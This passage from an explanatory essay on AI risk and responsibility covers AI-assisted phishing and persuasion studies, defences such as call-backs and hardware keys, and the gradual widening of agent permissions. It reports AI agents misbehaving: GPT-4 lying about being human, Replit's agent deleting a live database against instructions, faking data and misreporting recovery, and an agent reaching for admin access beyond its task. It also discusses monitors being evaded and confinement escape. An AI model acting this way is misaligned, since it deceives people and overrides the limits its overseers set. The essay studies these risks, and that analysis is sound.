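AI can also deceive people by phone. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that called people and held the whole conversation. The 240 volunteers played employees of an invented company, and 52% gave away sensitive information. The figure might well be lower among real employees, who have more to lose than volunteers with invented secrets.

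Building trust slowly also works. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators at building the trust that romance scams depend on. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the humans. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) adds that these conversations lasted a week and that popular safety filters detected none of the scam dialogues.

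Criminals evidently still find people worth attacking. Francia and colleagues note that Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches treats attacks on people as a major concern, even though software flaws and AI play a growing part. They caution that industry reports count different things, which makes it hard to tell whether attacks are becoming more targeted.

In the Arup fraud and in all of these trials, people decided to deceive someone and chose the aim, and the AI supplied the words, the voice or the face. These cases are evidence of what an AI could do if it set out to deceive an operator, but they are weak evidence of whether it would. In an older case, the model made up the lie itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers had it ask an online worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed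 to be a person with poor eyesight. The testers had set the task and helped the model carry it out.

The negligence objection is in some trouble whoever has the idea, because the operator who is deceived may have taken every reasonable care.

### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can win people over by open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they set several models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and prepared for about eight hours. In text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, the AI moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared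 with about 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', the two were equally persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months. That is reassuring about elections but less so about access, because an operator only has to be deceived once to grant it.

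None of this shows that an AI could talk an engineer into breaking a safety rule. Even for ordinary behaviour, a change of opinion is a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions, which raised the share who signed by up to 19.7 percentage points on average across their two experiments. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

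Signing a petition is also easy and breaks no rule, whereas an operator who bypasses a procedure may lose their job. The finding about sympathisers may still be relevant, since social engineers often ask for something the target already wants to do, such as helping a locked-out colleague.

Arguing and impersonating seem to be different skills. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that tailoring an argument to the person added less than one percentage point to its effect. In Czybik's phishing trial, tailoring more than doubled the number of clicks. A good argument about taxes can persuade a stranger, but a phishing email has to look as if it came from someone with a reason to write to the recipient. The persuasion experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an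 AI can impersonate someone like a finance director.

They are more relevant to people with the authority to grant access. An impostor has to get past a company's rules, but an AI that openly convinced the chief executive could have the rules changed. No experiment has tested anything close to that, and a chief executive would normally hear from other advisers.

### Does training help?

Researchers have tested the phishing training that Richards and colleagues take as their model for resisting AI deception, and the results are mostly discouraging.

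*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study of simulated phishing on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The centre randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Staff who clicked on a phishing link saw a page that taught them how to avoid such attacks if they were in a training group, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

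On average, the trained staff's failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained staff. The topic of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once. That is about what one would expect if each message had a 10% chance of fooling each person. The same arithmetic that applied to many operators applies to many employees:

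| Chance that a message fools one employee | Chance that the employee clicks at least once in eight messages | Chance that at least one of 100 employees clicks on a single message |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 8.3% (10% less the effect of training) | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% |

The table treats clicks as independent, which is only roughly true, and a click is usually only the start of a break-in. Still, an organisation that one click could ruin gains almost nothing from training of this quality. Its staff would need to be about a hundred times harder to fool, and even then one message in ten would fool somebody.

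Part of the trouble at San Diego was that people ignored the lessons, ending more than half of the sessions within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the lessons themselves helped, because people who finished the non-interactive pages showed no such improvement.

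Lain and colleagues' *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which studied 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that training delivered in this way did not help and may have made people more likely to click. Their later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, staff did just as well if they only received emails warning them of the consequences of failing another test.

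Some evidence suggests that training and warnings help. Training has worked in many laboratory studies, where volunteers spend time on the material. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of another workforce of 19,000 that found a benefit, although it had no randomised control group. In Figueiredo's phone trial, 77% of the volunteers who had received no warning gave sensitive information to the automated caller, compared with 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. A fresh, specific warning can evidently help a lot, but a third of the best-warned volunteers still gave away information, and an employer can hardly give a warning before every phone call.

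### Checks that work on people who have been fooled

Some defences do not require anyone to notice the deception. The simplest is a *call-back*, in which an employee who is asked to move money or reset a password ends the conversation and calls the supposed sender on a number from the company's own directory. A forged voice does not help an attacker who cannot answer that phone. In the Arup case, calling the real finance chief before the first transfer would probably have prevented the fraud.

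Calling back has to be mandatory. If employees do it only when something seems odd, the defence again depends on their alertness, and a good deepfake won't seem odd. The check can also fail if the intruder has already broken into the phone system or altered the directory, as a capable AI inside the company's network might.

*Two-person approval* means that no one can carry out a dangerous action alone. If a forged request would fool each of two approvers one time in 10, and they judge it separately, it will fool both one time in 100. The gain disappears if the second person signs because the first did, or if both attend the same forged meeting. The second approver should therefore confirm the request through a different channel.

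A *hardware key* protects log-ins. It is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps, and it works roughly like this:

1. The website sends the employee's browser a random number that it will use only once.
2. The key signs the number with a secret that never leaves the device and that belongs to that website's exact address.
3. The website checks the signature and lets the employee in.

Even a perfect copy of the real page has a different address, so the security key produces nothing that would work on the real site, and the attacker fails even if the employee is fooled.

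In the summer of 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages that led to a fake login page, and three of them typed in their passwords. The attackers still couldn't get in, because Cloudflare also required a hardware key. At about the same time, similar messages fooled employees of the communications company Twilio, and the attackers accessed customer data.

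A hardware key would not have helped at Arup, because the employee was entitled to be logged in. An attacker can also call the help desk, pretend to have lost the key and ask for a replacement. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what an intruder can do with one stolen account, by giving each account only the access its owner needs and dividing the network into sections. They consider such technical controls more reliable than awareness.

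Alertness is more useful when an organisation can combine reports from many people. Lain's 2021 study found that employees could together detect phishing campaigns effectively by reporting suspicious emails. If only 5% of recipients report an email, at least one report is almost certain among 100 recipients, and the company can then delete the other copies. AI may weaken this defence because it can send each person a different message. People in Francia's survey were also less likely to choose to report an email the more personal it was.

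All these checks confirm who is asking or limit what one person can do. They do little to stop authorized people from approving the wrong action when they are given a false account of events. The authentication of nuclear launch orders has the same weakness.

### Who is to blame when it works?

Some victims of deception are careless. The American bleach maker Clorox claims in a 2025 lawsuit that help-desk workers at its contractor Cognizant gave an intruder new passwords without checking who was calling. Clorox puts the damage from the 2023 break-in at $380 million. Cognizant denies that it was responsible for Clorox's security. If Clorox's account is right, this is the kind of lapse objectors have in mind.

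If the worker had instead asked every question in the procedure, and the caller had answered them all from stolen records, the worker would have been no more negligent than the bank clerk fooled by a skilled impostor. A help desk can't turn away everyone who passes its checks. In such cases, the second version of the objection, that someone was at fault, is wrong about the person who gave the access.

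An objector can reply, often rightly, that the organisation was negligent to let so much depend on one person's judgment. If a call-back takes $10 of an employee's time and could prevent a loss of $25 million, skipping it is negligent under Hand's test whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 2.5 million. Workload, time pressure, workplace norms and imperfect defences also affect who falls for a message, and managers control most of these. Francia and colleagues cite these factors in rejecting the habit of calling users "the weakest link".

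The objection still holds in that form, but the remedy is for an organisation to arrange its work so that one deceived employee cannot do much harm, because telling people to be careful achieves little. This is quite feasible for a bank or a nuclear command. A waterworks with two employees can't easily require two approvals at three in the morning, and may reasonably decide that one person needs to be able to act alone.

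Even a well-designed procedure needs exceptions for a lost key, an approver who is ill or an emergency. Attackers already look for these exceptions, usually one company at a time. An AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once could try the help desks of a whole industry in an evening, and it would need only one to make an exception that seemed reasonable.

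## How does access grow when no single step is reckless?

An AI may not have to deceive anyone to get broad access. People may grant it a little at a time, because each addition saves work and the last one caused no trouble. Someone who later looked for the reckless step might find only many sensible decisions, most of them made by people who didn't know about the others.

Access tends to start growing when a system proves useful. Engineers check its work, find few mistakes and begin to check less. Their colleagues then build other work on its output, and the people who used to do the job move on or get out of practice. By then it is hard to take the access away, and anyone who proposes doing so has to justify it even though nothing has gone wrong.

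### An agent at a power company

Suppose that a company running the local electricity network of a mid-sized region buys an AI agent. Over three years, its operations manager gives the agent more to do:

| When | What the agent may do | Why the manager agrees | What she should still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in year one | Read equipment logs and point out likely faults | It can't change anything, and it spots failing transformers early | Very little |
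| Late in year one | Draft changes to equipment settings | An engineer reads every draft | Does the engineer have time to read them properly? |
| Year two | Make the changes that an engineer has approved | Engineers sometimes mistype settings when they copy them across | Can the company undo a bad change, and what else can the agent's account reach? |
| Year three | Deal with routine faults alone at night | Power comes back sooner, and the record is clean | Can someone awake take over, and do the safety devices work without the agent? |

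A reasonable manager would hesitate to give the agent the night work. But this may well be safer than relying on one tired person in a control room, if relays still cut off faulty equipment without the agent and an on-call engineer can override it.

She can also compare the review's cost with its benefit. Suppose the agent drafted 10,000 changes in the past year and engineers rejected 20, but none of those would have cut off anyone's power. At five minutes per draft, the reviews took about 830 hours and cost $75,000. If a serious outage costs $5 million, the review passes Hand's test only if it prevents at least one such outage every 67 years. It would be hard to call her negligent for cutting it back.

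But the clean record supports her less than it seems to, just as 80 years without an unauthorised nuclear launch can't prove that the yearly chance is tiny. Ten thousand changes without a serious error make an error rate above about 3 in 10,000 hard to believe, but a rate just below that would still mean almost three serious errors a year. She has one clean year, and would need about 200 to show from the record alone that serious errors happen less than once in 67 years. The arithmetic also treats all changes as alike, but those made on the night of a great storm may be unlike any in the record.

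The person who approves an agent's permissions judges them one at a time. An agent that can read substation passwords but can't send messages is fairly harmless, and so is one that can send messages but can't read the passwords. An agent that can do both could leak them. Five permissions make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190. Adding the twentieth permission creates 19 new pairs, none of which are listed on the form the approver signs.

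In year four, two night-shift engineers retire, and someone in another department decides not to replace them, to save money. The decision gives the agent no new permission, but from then on the company can't easily switch the agent off. A reasonable manager who saw the whole sequence would object at this point if asked.

### Do people keep checking?

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before language models existed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it.

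Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80% and 20% correctly.

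People seem to monitor a machine less well when it is very steady. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people caught 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. A manager's staff may therefore be worst at catching the failures of the agent that has best earned her trust.

The largest body of evidence from ordinary work concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, many ask permission before each risky command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

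In a test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and at some point replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers might have looked harder if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace human approval with an automated check. But the decline within a session fits older experiments well.

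Many users stop reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

Users let an AI agent run without approval more often as they gain experience with it. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports from an Anthropic study of February 2026 that new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic, as quoted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls this a "steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise a competent assistant if the users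 do keep watching.

People who supervise AI agents have more to watch. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which CFA UK shared with finance professionals, reports that the agents' longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation.

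People still use their judgment when a request seems worth reviewing. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of its individual commands. A power company could therefore ask its engineers to approve a plan for the night instead of 200 separate settings.

### When a careful company takes the human out

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and small-team accounts. A second AI program now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. On the dangerous commands from the test, it did far better than the people:

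| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human tester alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Both together | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's statement that the testers caught only six commands that the program let through. Keeping the human as well would therefore have added about half a percentage point. A company that had seen these figures and still relied on people clicking "approve" might be negligent, even though keeping a human in the loop can seem like the obvious precaution.

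A human reviewer and an AI agent are unlikely to fail for the same reason, whereas two AI programs from one developer might. The table doesn't measure this advantage of human review. The safety company Apollo Research tested the automated check with attacks designed to get past it, and the check still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Those attacks were harsher than ordinary use, but an AI that was hiding something would also try to make its actions look routine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

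At Anthropic, a check stopped an agent from using far more access than its task required. The agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Nobody had decided to grant that much access, though a tired engineer could easily have approved it.

### Agents that damaged what they could change

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a network for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told it not to change anything, but it deleted his live database and made up data to cover the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, Fortune (2025)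 reports, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

Lemkin's instruction was a request to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. Separating the databases is an old precaution that takes fairly little effort, so this case fits the objector's argument well.

Amazon's case is more disputed. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent change a system that customers used, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. One employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without stepping in, according to The Decoder. Amazon replied that a misconfigured access role was to blame and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It has since required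 a second engineer to review access to live systems.

Amazon is probably right that a person made the mistake. A spokesperson told the technology site The Stack that Kiro asks for permission by default, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". So even one of the world's most experienced computing companies misjudged what that role could do. Nobody has to be reckless for that to happen, because people add permissions when they need them and seldom remove them later. Amazon gave a similar explanation for an outage of its shopping site that involved AI tools, saying its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

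Smaller accidents are common enough that newspapers report them as funny stories. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who gave an agent 11 repair jobs on copies of his files. Ten went smoothly, but in the last, the agent followed shortcuts out of the test folder and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Other programmers blamed the developer for having no remote backup. A Claude agent correcting page numbers for a law professor in Chicago deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but he had copies on Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also mentions a company database that an agent deleted in nine seconds and a television show that missed its broadcast after an agent deleted the edit.

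In most of these cases, someone could afterwards name the missing precaution, and it would usually have taken little effort. This is good but limited evidence for the objection, because people can pick out with hindsight the one precaution that would have helped from the many that nobody needed. These were also accidents by agents doing ordinary jobs, and a backup can repair that kind of damage but is much less useful if an agent has switched off a town's water.

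### How exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how competent people accepted a growing danger step by step before the space shuttle *Challenger* accident. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers had known for years that the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets did not work as designed. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings that sealed the joints, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They studied the damage, calculated that the ring had material to spare, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they did the same analysis and accepted that too. Each safe return made it easier to accept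 the risk again. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal.

Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules, which required this kind of review, and that following them was why nobody saw how far the managers had drifted. Many had assumed that they broke the rules and risked lives to keep to the schedule.

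The power company could drift in the same way. Its engineers start by reading every draft, then only the unusual ones, then a sample. Each time, they justify reading fewer drafts by the fact that there have been no outages. When the agent makes an error and quickly corrects it, they come to see the error as one of its known quirks.

*Challenger* also offers some support for the objection. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that the joint could kill a crew. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against it because of the cold, and managers overruled them. Data that anyone could have plotted in an afternoon supported their advice. All four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

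So a series of reasonable steps can still add up to negligence if nobody looks at the whole series. An organisation that knows about drift can guard against it by giving every permission an expiry date, listing once a year everything an agent can reach, and planting a few false requests to see whether reviewers still catch them. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by showing them computer-made images of weapons in passengers' bags. All three measures cost a power company little compared with the possible loss, so leaving them out would probably fail Hand's test. The objector is then right that there was fault, but it lies with the organisation for never reviewing the grants together, rather than with the person who made any particular grant.

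### Why the access is hard to take back

An annual review is useful only if the company can act on it. Suppose that in year five the power company finds that its agent can reach far more than anyone intended. Removing the extra access may stop other software that now relies on it, and removing the agent would require night-shift engineers, whom the company no longer employs.

Programmers are already getting used to working this way. Anthropic reports that people who used its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026 spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

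Skills can fade within months. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so some other change may explain the drop. But if AI was the cause, a clinic that stopped using it would for a time be worse at finding growths than one that had never used it.

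People may also never learn the skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that once firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, both have less reason to invest in learning it. A student who expects AI to run power networks by 2030 will study something else. The company then comes to depend on the agent partly because people expected that it would.

### Did people promise to keep AI off the internet?

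In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would soon run military and other critical systems. He expected the promise to keep a human in the loop to be broken, as an earlier one had been: "everyone was saying we wouldn't connect AI to the internet". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him in support of the view that humanity could lose control of AI by gradually handing that control over to it.

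Aschenbrenner doesn't name anyone who said it, but some people did propose confinement. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed in 2012 how to confine a very capable AI so that it could only answer questions. The physicist Max Tegmark said in 2023 that people concerned with safety had long advised against letting AI write code or use the internet, and that companies had allowed both. But others in the same small circle never expected confinement to last. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, played a confined AI in typed conversations and twice talked a volunteer into letting him out.

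No large developer seems to have had a policy of keeping its models off the internet. OpenAI gave a version of GPT-3 a simple web browser in 2021, and considered the risk low because the model could only search and follow links. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 without web access, but OpenAI began adding it four months later. Web access had been a missing feature, and there is no sign that OpenAI had committed to withholding it.

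The precedent is weaker than it sounds. It shows only that companies selling a weaker kind of machine were little influenced by a precaution that outsiders had recommended for a kind that did not yet exist. Connecting a chatbot to the web was also cheap, popular and almost harmless at the time, whereas the owner of a power station has far more to lose. American nuclear plants, for example, isolate their reactor safety systems and send data out through devices that physically can't carry anything back in. Aschenbrenner himself wants the most capable AI systems to run on air-gapped computers, so he presumably thinks such separation can last.

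Industrial controllers are a better precedent for his forecast. Operators have left tens of thousands of them exposed to the internet despite years of warnings. Unlike the nuclear plants, most of the water utilities had no regulator that could compel them to act.

### Could it happen with nobody at fault?

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. This could happen even if no AI plotted anything and each did what its owner asked. Managers and officials would hand over decisions because AI decided better and faster, and because they had to keep up with rivals who did the same. As a result, people could permanently lose their influence over what happens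 to them, and possibly die out.

If this is possible, a catastrophe does not require negligence, though it may still require human action, since people would make every transfer of authority. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues rely on would not help much, because they are large steps that people could recognise in time. Here the steps are small, and each would look like a success, with growth rising and services improving.

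The argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms, but nobody has observed the later ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that people could lose control through accumulated dependence, without a single decisive incident. But they argue that delegation alone does not mean losing control, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss would be permanent only if all realistic ways back closed, which has to be argued separately. The power company in year four has given up a great deal, but it could still hire engineers, which would be impossible if nobody anywhere was training them.

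### Reasons to expect resistance

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, thinks such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they see a change coming. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that the feedback in them runs only one way, with each loss of influence making the next more likely and nobody organising against it. He argues that people interpret what is happening, form movements and countermovements, adopt technology at different speeds in different countries, and sometimes recoil from it. A gradual trend could stall, branch or reverse.

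This complaint is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to shape politics and opinion. Jedlička's own list of neglected mechanisms also includes lock-in, which would help the AI stay in place.

The accidents with coding agents support him on a small scale. Replit separated its databases and Amazon added a reviewer, so in both cases damage led directly to narrower access. This works only if the damage is visible and small enough to survive, and someone connects it with the agent. A slow loss of skill produces no incident for anyone to react to. Damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights also caused no accident, until an O-ring failure led to the loss of *Challenger*.

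Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, put more weight on ordinary caution than on protest. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Businesses also have their own reasons to restrict systems they can't trust, and engineers have long known how to give a machine only the access its job requires.

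According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they noted in their 2024 book that self-driving cars progressed much more slowly than experts had expected, because the cars had to learn about rare situations on real streets. In the book, they favour protecting physical systems directly, for example by air-gapping power plants, however AI develops.

Some evidence favours them. The Anthropic study that found so much trust among programmers found few agents at work outside software in February 2026. Binding standards require operators of the American high-voltage grid to staff their control rooms with certified people, so those companies could not leave an agent alone at night. The standards generally don't cover local networks like the one in the example. Caution may also delay agents less than it used to. When Anthropic changed its default in August, it let large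 organisations opt in while their administrators reviewed the change, but it planned to switch them over within about a month.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and power grids while Kulveit and colleagues are right about software companies. Programmers can undo most mistakes, so it makes sense for them to trust AI quickly. The disagreement is about whether the same habits will spread to places where mistakes are permanent.

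If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we should find operators of dangerous systems still refusing agents certain permissions years after the agents have proved reliable, and withdrawing permissions about as readily as they grant them. If access only ever grows, and planted errors get past reviewers in control rooms as often as they got past Anthropic's testers, the gradual account becomes much more likely. The simplest test is to switch an agent off for one night each year and see whether the staff can manage, and whether they find it harder each time. Anthropic could count its users' approvals because it runs the software they click on. Hardly any utility publishes comparable figures, so a manager deciding how far to trust an agent usually has only her own company's record to go on.

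## Does competition make it rational to give AI access?

The manager at the power company could have kept her engineers on the night shift without losing business, because no other company runs cables to her customers' homes. A software company, a trading firm or an air force may fall behind if its rivals let AI act without waiting for a person. It may then consider the danger, accept it and give AI access.

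### An example with two rivals

Two rivals each decide whether to keep human approval for what their AI does or to automate. If both keep it, each gets 3, in arbitrary units of profit or security. If one automates alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both automate, each gets 2, because both have lost human judgment and neither is faster.

Automating also adds a risk of catastrophe that would hurt both sides. Let x be the expected loss to each side (the chance of catastrophe times its size) when one party automates. If both automate, each side expects to lose 2x. One party's results are then:

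| | Rival keeps approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | 1 − x |
| Automate | 4 − x | 2 − 2x |

If the rival keeps approval, automating is better when 4 − x > 3. If the rival automates, automating is better when 2 − 2x > 1 − x. Both conditions simplify to x < 1, so a party can decide without guessing what its rival will do.

| What the two parties do | Results if x = 0.5 | Results if x = 1.5 |
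|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 3 each | 3 each |
| One automates | 3.5 for that party, 0.5 for the other | 2.5 for that party, −0.5 for the other |
| Both automate | 1 each | −1 each |

When x is 0.5, each party does half a point better by automating, whatever the other does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because both automate and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept approval. When x is 1.5, each party does half a point better by keeping approval, so both get 3 without a treaty or a regulator.

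Pinker and Ng in effect expect x to be above 1 and everyone to know it. That is plausible for an AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons, but much less obvious for an agent that repairs software or manages warehouse stock.

The parties can act only on their estimates of x. Suppose each side would lose 1,500 in a catastrophe. If the chance of one is 1 in 1,000, x is 1.5 and both should hold back. If it is 1 in 3,000, x is 0.5 and both will automate. Because these chances are hard to measure, two careful rivals could both settle on the lower figure when the higher one was true. Each would then expect a payoff of 1 from automating, when the true expected payoff was −1.

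Even a large, well-known risk may not deter the parties from automating. The example assumes that each party adds its own risk. If one automated party is enough to bring on the disaster, and a second makes it no likelier, the loss is x whether one or both automate. A party whose rival has already automated then gets 2 − x by automating and 1 − x by holding back, so automating is better however large x is. With x at 1.5, both parties would be content to hold back together, but each would automate if it expected the other to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an even bleaker result for a race to build AI that matches people at every mental task. If the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hit everyone, the racers go ahead as though the risk did not exist.

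The example is also too gloomy because most rivals meet more than once. Suppose they make the same choice every year, with x at 0.5, and each will automate permanently once it catches the other doing so. Automating first gains half a point in the first year and loses two points in every later year, so only a party that cared very little about the future would do it. But this deterrent works only if each can see what the other is doing, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an engineer reads every request or clicks "approve" without reading. It also fails if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently.

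### Races and selection

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the argument its best-known mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which represents how likely the team is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

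Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins with a score of −0.1 against −0.3. The weaker team can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.7, which raises its score to 0. The stronger team can regain the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.85, but it then runs a 15% risk of disaster that it would not have chosen without a competitor.

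Armstrong and his colleagues gave a disaster the value zero, so in their model it is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow it to be worse. Their co-authors include Swoboda and Uuk, who analysed the checkpoints argument. They model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control seems bad enough, pausing is in the self-interest of one or both states. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

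Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived downside is growing, and cite experts' statements and opinion polls. Polls are only indirect evidence, since the beliefs of a few governments and companies matter most.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also deny that racing is in anyone's interest. They start from a table much like the one above and lower the value of the outcome where both sides race, to reflect risks such as nuclear instability. Even in the revised table, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their case therefore also depends on the claims that a state can influence whether its rival races, and that winning may be worth less than it appears because the loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. The second claim matters because if automating alone earned 3 instead of 4, a party whose rival held back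 would have no reason to automate.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition can spread automation even if managers never make this kind of calculation, because companies that rely more on AI would outgrow the rest. Suppose one company in ten automates and grows by 20% a year, while the others grow by 5%, and no manager changes course. If all the companies start at the same size, the automated ones will do more than 60% of the business after 20 years.

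Hendrycks extends this to the AI systems themselves, since people copy the ones that perform best. One objection is that people also breed dogs, and have bred them to be obedient. Hendrycks replies that developers will be able to judge an AI only by whether it achieves its goals, so they may favour systems that deceive people well. The better developers can test for deception, the weaker this reply is. Selection also favours caution wherever regulators shut down dangerous companies or customers leave them, as happens with airlines.

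In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify the ways AI could harm whole societies. Their first category is harm from AI that many people built and for which no one is uniquely accountable. In one of their stories, every company does what its market rewards. The companies automate their management to keep up with each other, until they trade mainly among themselves and use up resources that people need to live.

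### The military case for speed

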